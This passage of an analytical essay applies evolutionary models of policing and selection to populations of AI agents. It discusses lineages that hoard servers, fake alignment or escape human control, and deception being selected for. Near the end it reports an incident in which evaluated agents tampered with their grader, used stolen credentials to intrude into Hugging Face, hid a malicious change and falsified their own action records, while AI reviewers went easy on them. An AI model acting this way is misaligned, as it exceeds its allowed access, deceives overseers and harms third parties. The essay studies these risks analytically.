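Second-order free riders don't destroy this arrangement, because punishers are sometimes indispensable. With *τ* = 3, punishment requires at least four punishers in a group. If there are exactly four, any one that stopped would end the punishment and lose the benefits of cooperation, whereas a punisher in a group with more could stop and lose nothing. Selection therefore favours punishers when groups with exactly four punishers are common enough and turns against them when most groups have more, so the population settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. When Boyd, Gintis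 and Bowles added members that cooperate if they see enough signals but never punish, these replaced the ordinary non-punishers, and the share of punishers barely changed.

Punishment is harder to establish when punishers are rare. If they make up 1 percent of the population and groups form at random, a punisher finds exactly three others among its 17 companions in about one group in 1,700. At 20 percent, it does so in about one group in four. Signaling therefore lowers rare punishers' payoffs and almost always achieves nothing.

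A little assortment solves this in some conditions. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set relatedness at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. A rare punisher then has about 1.2 fellow punishers on average, and the necessary three in some groups. Punishers with a *τ* of 1, 2 or 3 could invade when the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, but none could invade at any *τ* when the benefit was only twice the cost. With *τ* = 3, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains that higher values of *τ* would allow, but punishers with a higher *τ* couldn't spread from that point.

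Restrained developers could copy the design. Suppose the five agree that those who sign up will cut off hoarders once there are at least three signatories. If exactly three sign, each knows that leaving would end the scheme. If four sign, any one of them can leave without ending it, so the number tends to fall back to three. Members gain more from the scheme than they give up, but with no spare members, one bankruptcy would end it.

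The signal must also cost enough to deter "liars", who in the model signal, benefit from the cooperation that follows and never punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles calculate a minimum signalling cost that keeps them out. A developer's promise to police would fall below that minimum if it cost nothing to make, but an enforcement fund the developer had already paid into might meet it.

### Expulsion, exit and walking away

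Punishers can also gain from a better group in future. In Frank's ostracism model, members interact in two periods, and cooperators may pay to expel selfish members after the first. Cooperation costs a fraction *d* of fitness, expulsion has a cost *c*, and *K* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. Policing spreads from zero if

*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*)

For six unrelated members and a *d* of 0.30, policing spreads only if the policer's loss is no more than 0.19 when the two periods have equal weight, or 1.9 when the second counts ten times as much. Expulsion therefore benefits policers most in long relationships. Coding agents that meet once to share a server have no second period to improve. Frank says that the future benefit only partly overcomes second-order free riding, because an unrelated policer in a group of *n* gets just 1/*n* of that benefit.

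Theorists have also tried to explain punishment that doesn't benefit the punisher. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis explore the hypothesis that many people are predisposed to punish even when it lowers their fitness relative to the rest of their group. Such a trait can last if groups with punishers do well enough against groups without them. Developers could build the same predisposition into their agents, but competition within the market would still select against it.

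Punishment can also spread from rarity if members can stay out of the shared project. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss a model by the mathematician Christoph Hauert and colleagues in which some individuals, called loners, live by a solitary activity instead. Loners can invade a population of defectors, and punishers can then invade the loners. However, the population may go on cycling between cooperation, defection and staying out.

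Leaving a bad partner avoids much of the burden of punishing it. In simulations by Aktipis, cooperators that moved away after a partner defected outperformed every other strategy tested, including tit-for-tat. The one who leaves gets the benefit, so there is no second-order free riding. But defectors won when new partners were easy to find, presumably because they too could move on quickly. An online market for coding agents makes it very easy to find new customers, so customers who leave might only send the hoarder to the next customer unless they also warn others.

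### Bees, wasps and Swiss cantons

Honeybees police one another even though a worker's interests differ from her sisters'. Workers can't mate, but in many bees, wasps and ants they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so selection favours laying eggs. Other workers may police this by eating the eggs.

Whether eating them pays depends on how many males the queen mated with. By the measure in Frank's review, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is

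1/4 + 1/(2*n*)

where *n* is the queen's effective number of mates. With one mate, the other worker's sons are the closer relatives, at 3/4. With two mates there is a tie, and with ten the figure is 0.30. So if each worker-laid male takes the place of one queen-laid male, selection favours policing when the queen has more than two effective mates. If ten worker-laid males displaced only eight queen-laid ones, it would take more than 3.3.

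Evidence from social insects fits this well. Honeybee queens mate many times, and Frank cites experiments by Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) in which honeybee workers identified and removed eggs laid by other workers. Workers' sons are rare in species whose queens mate with several males, but sometimes common in species whose queens mate once. *The evolution of competition and policing* likewise reports that in the wasp family that includes hornets and yellowjackets, policing is heaviest where relatedness is lowest.

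Second-order free riding causes little trouble here because a worker benefits from each egg she eats, whether or not other workers police. If the queen has ten mates, a worker that makes room for a queen-laid male replaces a male related to her by 0.30 with one related by 0.50. Eating an egg takes little effort and is safe because the egg can't retaliate. The benefit doesn't depend on the colony becoming more productive. Frank says that workers prevented from reproducing might put more effort into the colony, but that stronger policing can also lead to more effort to evade it.

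A test of the theory on people ran into difficulties that an AI market would share. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli, 2011) compared crime and police spending in Switzerland's 26 cantons. It used a similarity index as a proxy for relatedness, with lower values for cantons that had larger populations or a higher proportion of foreigners. In 2009, cantons with higher similarity spent less on police (correlation −0.54) and had less crime after allowing for police spending (−0.81).

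Both results agree with the theory, but similarity may have had little to do with them, because the index largely separates small rural cantons from large urban ones, which differ in many other ways. Basel-Stadt, a city, spent about 770 francs per resident on policing and recorded 109 crimes per 1,000 people. Rural Appenzell Innerrhoden spent about 240 francs and recorded 27.

The effect of policing is just as hard to interpret. Cantons with more police spending had more crime (a correlation of +0.70), probably because crime leads to spending. When Kümmerli compared changes between 2005 and 2007, crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that raised spending and rose in the six that cut it. This is better evidence that policing works, but it comes from few cantons and a single interval. Someone comparing AI markets at one moment could likewise find the worst agents in the best-policed markets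 and wrongly conclude that policing doesn't work.

### The parliament of genes

The genes in one body have conflicting interests too. Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass either copy to an offspring with equal probability. A selfish genetic element is passed to more than half of the offspring, often harming the body. In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the other genes would suppress it, because they suffer the harm without sharing the gain and vastly outnumber it. He compared the genome to a parliament that prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the commonwealth.

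Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this argument holds. They studied "distorters", selfish genes that spread by changing a trait of the organism that carries them, such as its ratio of sons to daughters. Suppose a distorter is passed to 70 percent of its carrier's offspring but reduces their number by 10 percent. If a normal organism would have 100 offspring, the carrier has 90, and 63 of them inherit the distorter. An ordinary gene in a normal organism is passed to 50, so the distorter spreads.

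A gene elsewhere in the genome that silences the distorter spreads if silencing harms the body less than the distortion does. Here any harm below 10 percent would be small enough, and the actual harm is often tiny. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a suppressor destroys the RNA messages of a gene that skews the sex ratio. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* traces the suppressor's origin to a transcript of the distorter gene itself, which explains how it matches its target exactly.

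Suppression is more likely for two further reasons. Stronger distorters do more damage, so suppressors usually spread faster against them. Selection also tends to strengthen unsuppressed distorters to the point where they do more damage than suppressing them would. Distorters that do less damage than that can remain. By analogy, a coding lineage whose hoarding cost each customer less than an audit could survive indefinitely in a market that relied on customers' audits.

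The outcome also depends on how much of the genome gains from the distortion. Let this fraction be *θ*, and let *k* be the strength of a single distorter. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and each suppressor spreads quickly once it has arisen, Scott and West's formula for the average distortion over time becomes

*kθ*/(1 − *θ*)

They estimate *θ* at about 0.04 for the genes in human females that would gain from more daughters, which gives an average distortion of about 4 percent of *k*. At *θ* = 0.5 the average distortion equals *k*, so the rest of the genome provides no protection. The argument therefore fails when the cabal is no longer a minority. If four of the six coding lines earned more by hoarding, we couldn't expect the other two to restrain them in this way.

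Natural populations give the theory mixed support. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 strains of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and found widespread suppressors of a gene complex that kills rival sperm, which helps explain why the complex is rare. The complex falls outside Scott and West's model because it gains by killing sperm rather than by changing a trait of the body, but the wider genome still suppressed it. However, *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish elements that have persisted, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over.

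A gene that suppresses a distorter benefits because it sits in the same body, and silencing the distorter restores offspring that the body would otherwise lose. A developer that removes hoarders from its own servers benefits in much the same way, but if it tracks hoarders across the whole market, most of the benefit goes to its competitors.

### When the police become the power-seekers

A gene that suppresses a selfish gene can also benefit from it. Some yeast genes of the *wtf* family make a poison that reaches all of a parent's spores and an antidote that protects only the spores that inherit the gene. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a second gene, *wtf18-2*, whose protein imitates the antidote to the poison of *wtf13*. This protein rescues only the spores that carry *wtf18-2*. Spores with neither gene still die, so *wtf18-2* is also overrepresented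 in the next generation. It would lose that advantage if *wtf13* disappeared.

Rewarding AI policers from what they confiscate would create a similar dependence. Suppose that confrontations now gain each policer 0.10 times the hoarders' share, instead of causing a loss, and that each policer still loses 0.01 by watching. Policers then outgrow hoarders whatever share of the market each holds, so hoarders can no longer win by outnumbering them. But policers outgrow free riders only while hoarders hold more than 10 percent of the market, and hoarders outgrow free riders whenever policers hold less than 25 percent. No mixture of the three is stable. Free riders displace the policers, hoarders spread among the free riders, and policers return once there are enough hoarders to confiscate from, with each swing larger than the last. A policing lineage would gain most by letting hoarders multiply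 before it acted.

Policing also tends to fall to the members with the most resources. When Frank (1996) extended his model to members with unequal resources, those slightly above the average policed much more, while those slightly below soon stopped altogether. This happens because a given amount of policing takes a smaller fraction of a better-resourced member's fitness. Among the coding lines, the largest might end up doing all the policing, and the others would have good commercial reasons to let it.

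Suppose that this line holds 40 percent of the market. A rare hoarder from elsewhere loses 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08, which is more than its advantage of 0.05, so the market looks secure. Suppose a bad update then removes the same constraint from the policing line. That line already has access to everyone's logs and the means to cut off a competitor, and no other line has kept policing. With an advantage of 0.05, it would grow from 40 to 90 percent of the market in about 52 periods. The ordinary detection window would not apply, because this line starts with a large share and is the one doing the detecting.

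Spreading the work among several lines reduces this danger but brings back the free riders. Cells avoid this trade-off for ordinary genes because the fair division of chromosomes works like a lottery. A gene that can't affect the draw can increase its own copies only by increasing the number of offspring, so a policer has much less to suppress. Developers could also allocate spare servers by lottery, and hoarding agents would then gain nothing by competing for them. Agents could still gain by rigging the draw, so the lottery would have to be beyond their reach.

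## Human control over which AI lineages are copied

Restrained lineages that police one another lose their grip once hoarders hold enough of the market. Developers and customers face no such limit, because they don't have to outgrow the agents they reject. Suppose that people catch the sixth line of coding agents hoarding in a fraction *d* of periods, and cut its growth by 0.50 in each of those periods. Its advantage is then

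*S* = 0.05 − 0.50*d*

The power-seeking lineage loses market share if people catch it hoarding in more than one period in ten, whether it holds 1 percent of the market or 60 percent. Human selection could therefore stop an invader before any other lineage has to act. It would fail if customers depended too heavily on the agents to drop them, if nobody noticed the hoarding, or if the agents ran on servers that no customer or developer controlled.

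### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, distinguishes two ways AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls it.

Engineers have used this kind of breeding since the 1960s in genetic algorithms, which vary a set of candidate solutions, keep the best and repeat. The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs appeared, followed by parasites of the parasites, though nobody had selected for either. Tierra shows what unsupervised selection can produce, but it ran inside a closed system, so it does not show that programs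 can escape.

The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, because the agents also get better at improving themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the two sets of programming tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He is right that people do the selecting, since the researchers could change the tests or stop the run at any time. But they didn't choose the changes that the agents made to themselves, so people may not know what traits they are selecting even when they fully control which agents are copied.

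### The domestication argument

Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich treat evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees. The more that intelligent agents steer the process with foresight, the less it resembles blind natural selection. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility.

According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised. Dogs rarely attack people because owners put down dogs that do, or don't breed from them. Pit bulls and rottweilers are more aggressive towards other animals because some breeders wanted them to be.

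Companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful AI systems, so Boudry and Friederich see no reason to assume that market competition, however fierce, will favour selfish ones. But people can breed in traits they never wanted, such as the sixth line's hoarding, just as breeding dogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

Müller and colleagues argue that human control of farm animals shouldn't reassure us about AI, because breeders selected the animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easily people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess computers now play far better than grandmasters but are no harder to control. Chess programs only output moves, though, so they are weak evidence about agents that can rent servers and use passwords.

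Another objection is that no single group controls which AI models are copied. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, competitors and criminals select for different traits. Boudry still considers this domestication, with many breeders instead of one. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and their varied tastes made it less likely that one type would take over.

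Variety in what users want protects a population if users differ in their preferences for traits that affect power-seeking. Most buyers of coding agents want finished jobs, so thousands of separate choices could push every lineage in the same direction. Releasing weights publicly also removes the developer's simplest remedy, which is to recall a lineage, because other people already hold copies.

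The sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive and that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Boudry thinks current models mostly produce deceptive text when the story calls for it. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's fitness. However, developers can retrain a model only for deception they detect, and undetected deception may raise its fitness.

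### The PNAS exchange

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply by Müller and colleagues. The reply begins with the precautionary principle, as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this principle counts the risks of a technology but not the benefits lost by blocking it. He cites the suspension of a Covid vaccine over blood clots, when Covid itself caused far more clots. He is open to an exception for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible, so the disagreement is about whether AI evolution is such a risk.

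The reply also argues that people will increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because the systems are becoming too complex to understand from the inside. Boudry accepts this, but points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is weaker for AI systems because they may behave differently when people are watching. An agent that hoards only when it finds a rare opportunity could pass every inspection and still become the parent of the next version.

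By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems is dangerous and fundamentally different from controlled breeding. Boudry endorses the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and he thinks an accidental or deliberate release will probably happen at some point. He also accepts that imperfect attempts to eradicate such agents would favour those that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

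Müller and colleagues and Boudry still disagree about how soon humans might lose control over which AI lineages are copied, and how bad that would be. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the Covid virus came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, whereas AI systems have only ever been domesticated. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. That precedent is less reassuring for AI agents that can redesign themselves, because people write most computer viruses and defenders have time to catch up.

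### Helping the lineages that helped people

Neither side says how accurate human selection has to be. Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* for a market in which all copies of a lineage can fail together. Their model extends the compound-growth formula from their earlier paper.

In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, a copy either takes the aligned action, using a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people, or uses everything for its own replication. The lineage passes on *f*, the probability of taking the aligned action, which is lower in less constrained lineages. In a normal cycle, a copy that uses everything for replication leaves *m* successors, and one that takes the aligned action leaves *m*(1 − *c*).

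With probability *p*, however, the cycle brings a shock, such as a fault in the shared weights or a shortage of energy, and copies then need restoring. The lineage can restore *A* successors per copy without help. People add *H* more for each copy they choose to help. They choose an aligned copy with probability *q* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* is their accuracy, and at *q* = 0.5 they can't tell the two apart. Writing *r* for 2*q* − 1, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

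*p* log[(1 − *q*)*H* + *A* + *frH*] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

Suppose that people are perfectly accurate and the lineage can't restore itself. If its copies never help people, the first shock wipes them all out. If they always help, the lineage gives up growth in every normal cycle. The growth rate is highest where

*p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*)

which gives *f* = *p*/*c*. With a shock in 5 percent of cycles and a cost of 10 percent, the best lineage takes the aligned action half the time. If *m* is 2 and *H* is 1, it grows by 77.7 percent per cycle in the long run. A lineage that always takes the aligned action grows by 74.8 percent, and one that takes it a tenth of the time grows by 70.5 percent.

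Mistakes by people and self-restoration both reduce the reward for helping. A lineage that never helps would gain by starting to help a little only if

*prH*/[(1 − *q*)*H* + *A*] > (1 − *p*)*c*

The left side is the proportional gain in a shock, weighted by how often shocks occur, and the right side is the loss in normal cycles. Solving for *q* gives the minimum accuracy:

*q* > [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *A*/*H*) + *p*]/[(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

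Solving for *A*/*H* gives the maximum self-restoration, relative to what people provide:

*A*/*H* < *rp*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *q*)

The table keeps the same shock rate and cost.

| Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Minimum accuracy | Aligned share at 95 percent accuracy | Aligned share at perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 24% | 31% |
| 0.40 | 94% | 2.5% | 12% |
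| 0.53 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A lineage can therefore stop helping people long before it stops depending on them. Once it can restore just over half as much as people do, no degree of accuracy preserves any aligned behaviour.

The lineage can reach that point without getting any better at self-restoration. If people can restore only a fixed amount in total and the number of copies doubles, each copy gets half as much human help, and *A*/*H* doubles. In the table, raising *A*/*H* from 0.20 to 0.40 cuts the aligned share from 24 percent to 2.5 percent.

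A lineage might also put resources into its own backups. With 95 percent accuracy and *H* = 1, the aligned action gains 0.9 units of extra restoration in exchange for 0.1 units of normal growth, a ratio of nine to one. If backups offer a better ratio, selection favours putting resources into backups alone, and the aligned share drops straight to zero.

Rewarding good behaviour in normal cycles works better. Let *B* be a bonus, as a fraction of normal growth, that people give to the copies they judge to be aligned, and let *r* measure how well the bonuses reach the right copies. If *rB* is at least *c*, the aligned action never leaves a copy worse off, and selection favours taking it every time, however well the lineage can restore itself. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule. At 95 percent accuracy, a bonus of about 11 percent is enough. In the coding market, customers could give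 that bonus by renewing contracts with agents that return their servers.

The mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour depends on copies of one lineage acting independently, which is doubtful because copies of a model tend to behave alike. If they all took the same action in each cycle, a mixture would never be best. At 95 percent accuracy and the table's shock rate and cost, selection would favour a fully aligned lineage when *A*/*H* was below about 0.09 and a fully self-directed one above that. Lo and Zhao consider this case in an appendix. It may be more realistic for AI products, and it makes the tolerable level of self-restoration much lower.

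It is also unclear why people would restore the lineages that did them the most good. After an outage, a company will probably restart whichever lineage earns it the most money. If those are different lineages, *q* could be close to 0.5, and shocks would give no advantage to aligned behaviour.

Even where selection favours some aligned behaviour, there may be too little of it for people to thrive. In Lo and Zhao's model, self-directed activity reduces human population growth and aligned activity increases it. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence has no ceiling, people need an aligned share above one half, so the 45 percent in the table's first row would be too low. In a case where lineages could partly restore themselves, the aligned share became high enough within ten human generations in only 52 percent of 1,000 simulations. If lineages can't restore themselves at all,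 and human help shrinks with the human population, the lineages can't drive the human population to zero, because the AI population collapses as people decline.

### Who pays for checking

Targeting help accurately takes work, because someone has to find out what each lineage has been doing. Lo and Zhao compare people who help indiscriminately with people who give up some of their own payoff to check which lineages to help. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting aligned behaviour, the people who check always do worse than those who don't, just as policing lineages do worse than second-order free riders.

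People who check can persist if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once there are enough of them. Suppose they are 95 percent accurate and everyone else is 50 percent accurate. At least 54 percent of people must then check for average accuracy to reach the 74 percent minimum in the table's first row. Below that share, no aligned behaviour develops, so people gain nothing from checking and it becomes rarer still.

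Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, so it spreads or disappears over human generations. Companies can change their purchasing rules in a month, by copying one another or by obeying a regulator. This faster change could make checking collapse sooner, but it also makes the collapse easier to prevent. If every customer had to contribute to a shared auditor, none would save money by leaving the checking to others. Treating checking as inherited is therefore probably too pessimistic about institutions, although the incentive to free-ride exists either way.

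### When penalties favour appearances

People can also restrict the copying of lineages they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited responses to this penalty in a market without shocks or bonuses. A self-directed lineage does nothing to avoid the penalty. A compliant lineage helps people, which lowers its growth by 10 percent. A "display" lineage looks aligned but remains self-directed, which lowers its growth by 15 percent. An "escape" lineage reproduces outside human control, which lowers its growth by 20 percent. People misjudge 10 percent of the self-directed and compliant copies.

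| Cut in growth for copies judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 percent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 percent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The entries are growth factors relative to an unpenalised self-directed lineage. A weak penalty leaves self-direction as the best response. A very strong one also fails, because people wrongly penalise some compliant copies, and each mistake then does more damage. Display and escape avoid the penalty. Compliance wins only if the penalty is a cut of between about 12 and 56 percent.

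Better evaluation greatly widens that range. If people misjudged 5 percent of copies instead of 10, compliance would be the best response to any cut in copying above about 11 percent, including a total ban. But if looking aligned cost 11 percent instead of 15, no penalty would make compliance the best response at the original error rate. Developers therefore gain more from reducing evaluation errors, or making good behaviour hard to fake, than from harsher penalties.

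Some evidence supports the display response. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models when their written reasoning showed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. This concealment arose during training, not through competition between lineages, but a lineage that inherited the resulting weights would inherit it too.

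Constraints people have imposed may also fade once the penalties end. If people then help indiscriminately and helping lowers a lineage's copying rate by 5 percent, a fully aligned lineage that starts with half the population falls to about 7 percent after 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation. With targeted help the decline is much slower. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the average aligned share was still at least 87 percent after 50 AI generations, although it was heading for between 20 and 48 percent. An observer checking a few years after the penalties ended would see little sign of the change.

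### Self-designed successors

In Harris's model, programs design their own successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing that people give those successors. No design ever recurs, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation. If a program starts with one unit of computing, its descendants hold *Z*(*t*) units after *t* generations, before adjusting for the size of the whole population. The exponent is the value that *Z*(*t*)^(1/*t*) approaches as *t* grows.

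Suppose one coding agent's lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 in each of its first three generations and by 1.1 in every later one, while a rival lineage grows by a steady 1.2. The first lineage leads for ten generations, but the rival overtakes it in the eleventh, and the first lineage's share then falls towards zero because its exponent, or long-run growth factor, is 1.1 and the rival's is 1.2. A company that always funds the best current performer could therefore spend years funding a lineage that will lose in the long run.

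Human selection does not guarantee progress either. If a program and all its descendants propose only successors worse than themselves, people have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris rules this out with a condition he calls locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only produces more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges on the highest value that any lineage can reach or approach.

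The proof compares the growth rates of locked and unlocked programs. Suppose the highest reachable growth factor is 2 and η is 0.1. Locked lines with a factor of 1.95 keep growing at that rate. At most 90 percent of the successors of even the best unlocked programs are also unlocked, so the unlocked group can't sustain a factor above 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best locked lines therefore eventually take over.

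A developer could do something similar by keeping old versions available and continuing to run the best ones, but it would have to retain whole lines of faithful copies. If programs merely had a 10 percent chance of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves, Harris's guaranteed long-run growth factor would be only 0.2, and average fitness could keep rising and falling indefinitely.

Locking preserves whatever people reward, including deception. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and that programs inherit the two independently, so the fittest possible program has the highest value of both. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3. A fully capable and fully deceptive lineage then grows 1.3 times as fast as an equally capable honest one. Starting from one part in 10,000, it would overtake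 the honest lineage in about 35 generations, even though people allocate every unit of computing throughout.

This weakens Boudry and Friederich's reassurance, which assumes that breeders can select the traits they want. Boudry could reply that developers penalise deception, which would make its contribution negative, so selection in Harris's model would remove deception. Whether the contribution is positive or negative depends on how much deception goes unnoticed, just as a hoarder's advantage depends on *d*.

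Adding capability and deception together is also a strong assumption. If a program has to give up 4 points of capability to gain 3 points of deception, an honest program has the higher total. The sum also allows a useless program to earn resources by deception alone, which is less plausible where customers can see whether their software works. The result is most convincing for qualities that are hard to check, such as whether an agent hands back every password.

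Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. He accepts that programs could still evolve to exploit the tests. A developer could also face a disaster despite high average fitness, because one catastrophic program can outweigh everything the others achieve.

The model leaves out much that matters for an invasion, since its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or respond to what people do. People in the model also can't lose control of the computing resources, so it doesn't apply to an ecosystem scenario.

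### How firm the human hold is now

People still make most decisions about copying AIs. Lo and Zhao note that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. OpenAI decided to run these copies, so this was large-scale breeding rather than an ecosystem.

An incident in July 2026 makes it harder to describe AI systems as fully domesticated. Lo and Zhao report that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI capability evaluation spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had lost control of what running agents did, which is different from losing control over which lineages get successors. But a developer that can't contain its agents or trust its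 grading also has less control over which lineages it copies.

An agent that can copy itself, as in the demonstrations that Müller and colleagues cite, may still be unable to keep the copies running when people try to remove them. In Lo and Zhao's model, a self-directed lineage can grow without any human help if

*p* log *A* + (1 − *p*) log *m* > 0

Suppose the lineage grows by 10 percent in nineteen cycles out of twenty and suffers a shock, such as an attempt at removal, in the other. It then sustains itself if about 16 percent of its copies survive each shock. To measure whether a lineage can do this, an evaluation would need to follow a population of copies in an isolated environment through repeated attempts at removal, rather than test whether an agent can make one copy.

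Lo and Zhao concede that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate and say that their thresholds are not forecasts. Rana and Singh say that regulators can't enforce the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

Humans can also lose some control even if no AI escapes. If the sixth company lets its agents design the next version, its managers decide only which proposals get computing resources. They can still end the lineage by giving resources to none of them, but if every proposed version would keep passwords, they can't choose one that wouldn't.

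## Whether AI systems would police one another

People can't read every log and message that AI agents produce, so other AI systems may be the first to see an agent hoarding servers. To suppress that agent, they would have to notice the hoarding and be willing and able to act.

Policing stops a hoarder only if other agents notice it, act and succeed, so a shortfall at any step lowers the overall success rate. With the policing figures used earlier, a hoarder gains 0.05 per period and loses 0.20 if policing always works, so policing has to work more than a quarter of the time to make hoarding a net loss. If agents notice 60 percent of hoarders, act on 60 percent of those and succeed in 60 percent of the attempts, they stop only about 22 percent, and the hoarding lineage still grows.

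The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face produced the most detailed record so far of what agents do when other agents break the rules. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

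OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared software repository. This message board became the base for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

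### Noticing a defector

METR's investigation unintentionally tested AI systems as judges. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These reviewers often sided with the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

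The reviewers also missed problems nobody had asked them to look for. An early search for deception did not reveal that agents were falsifying the records of their own actions. A later search for record tampering found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7 percent of the total, but missed several cases the investigators knew about. METR saw no sign that the reviewers lied, but was not confident it would have caught them if they had.

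GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, so the reviewers may have favoured relatives, or they may be equally lenient with all models. The evidence can't distinguish the two, because METR did not have another company's model review the same transcripts. A proper test would have models from several developers judge the same transcripts, with and without the author's name, and compare their verdicts with those of careful human readers.

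The answer matters because a small bias can decide an invasion. Let *t* be the share of hoarders that a reviewer flags, and *f* the share of restrained agents that it flags by mistake. If every flagged agent loses 0.20 of its growth, the hoarder's advantage is

*S* = 0.05 − 0.20(*t* − *f*)

The reviewer therefore has to flag hoarders at a rate more than 25 percentage points above its rate of false alarms. A reviewer that flags 90 percent of hoarders and 5 percent of restrained agents does this easily, giving an *S* of −0.12. But if it flags only 25 percent of the hoarders from its own model family, *S* is +0.01 for those hoarders, and they spread even though the market is well defended against hoarders from other families.

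A monitor with no stake in the agents' project did better. According to SC Media, Hugging Face first detected the intrusion with its own triage system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. One success is encouraging, but we can't use it to estimate *t* or *f* without knowing how many intrusions the system misses or how many false alarms it raises.

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that the attacking agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they or others were doing was outside their task, but most went ahead anyway.

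### Willingness to act

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, but not all of the other 500 objected to it. A better measure comes from the 533 active agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 percent of them joined, some only briefly, so at most 53 stayed out.

METR describes one agent that recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to keep away from them. A different agent realised that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials.

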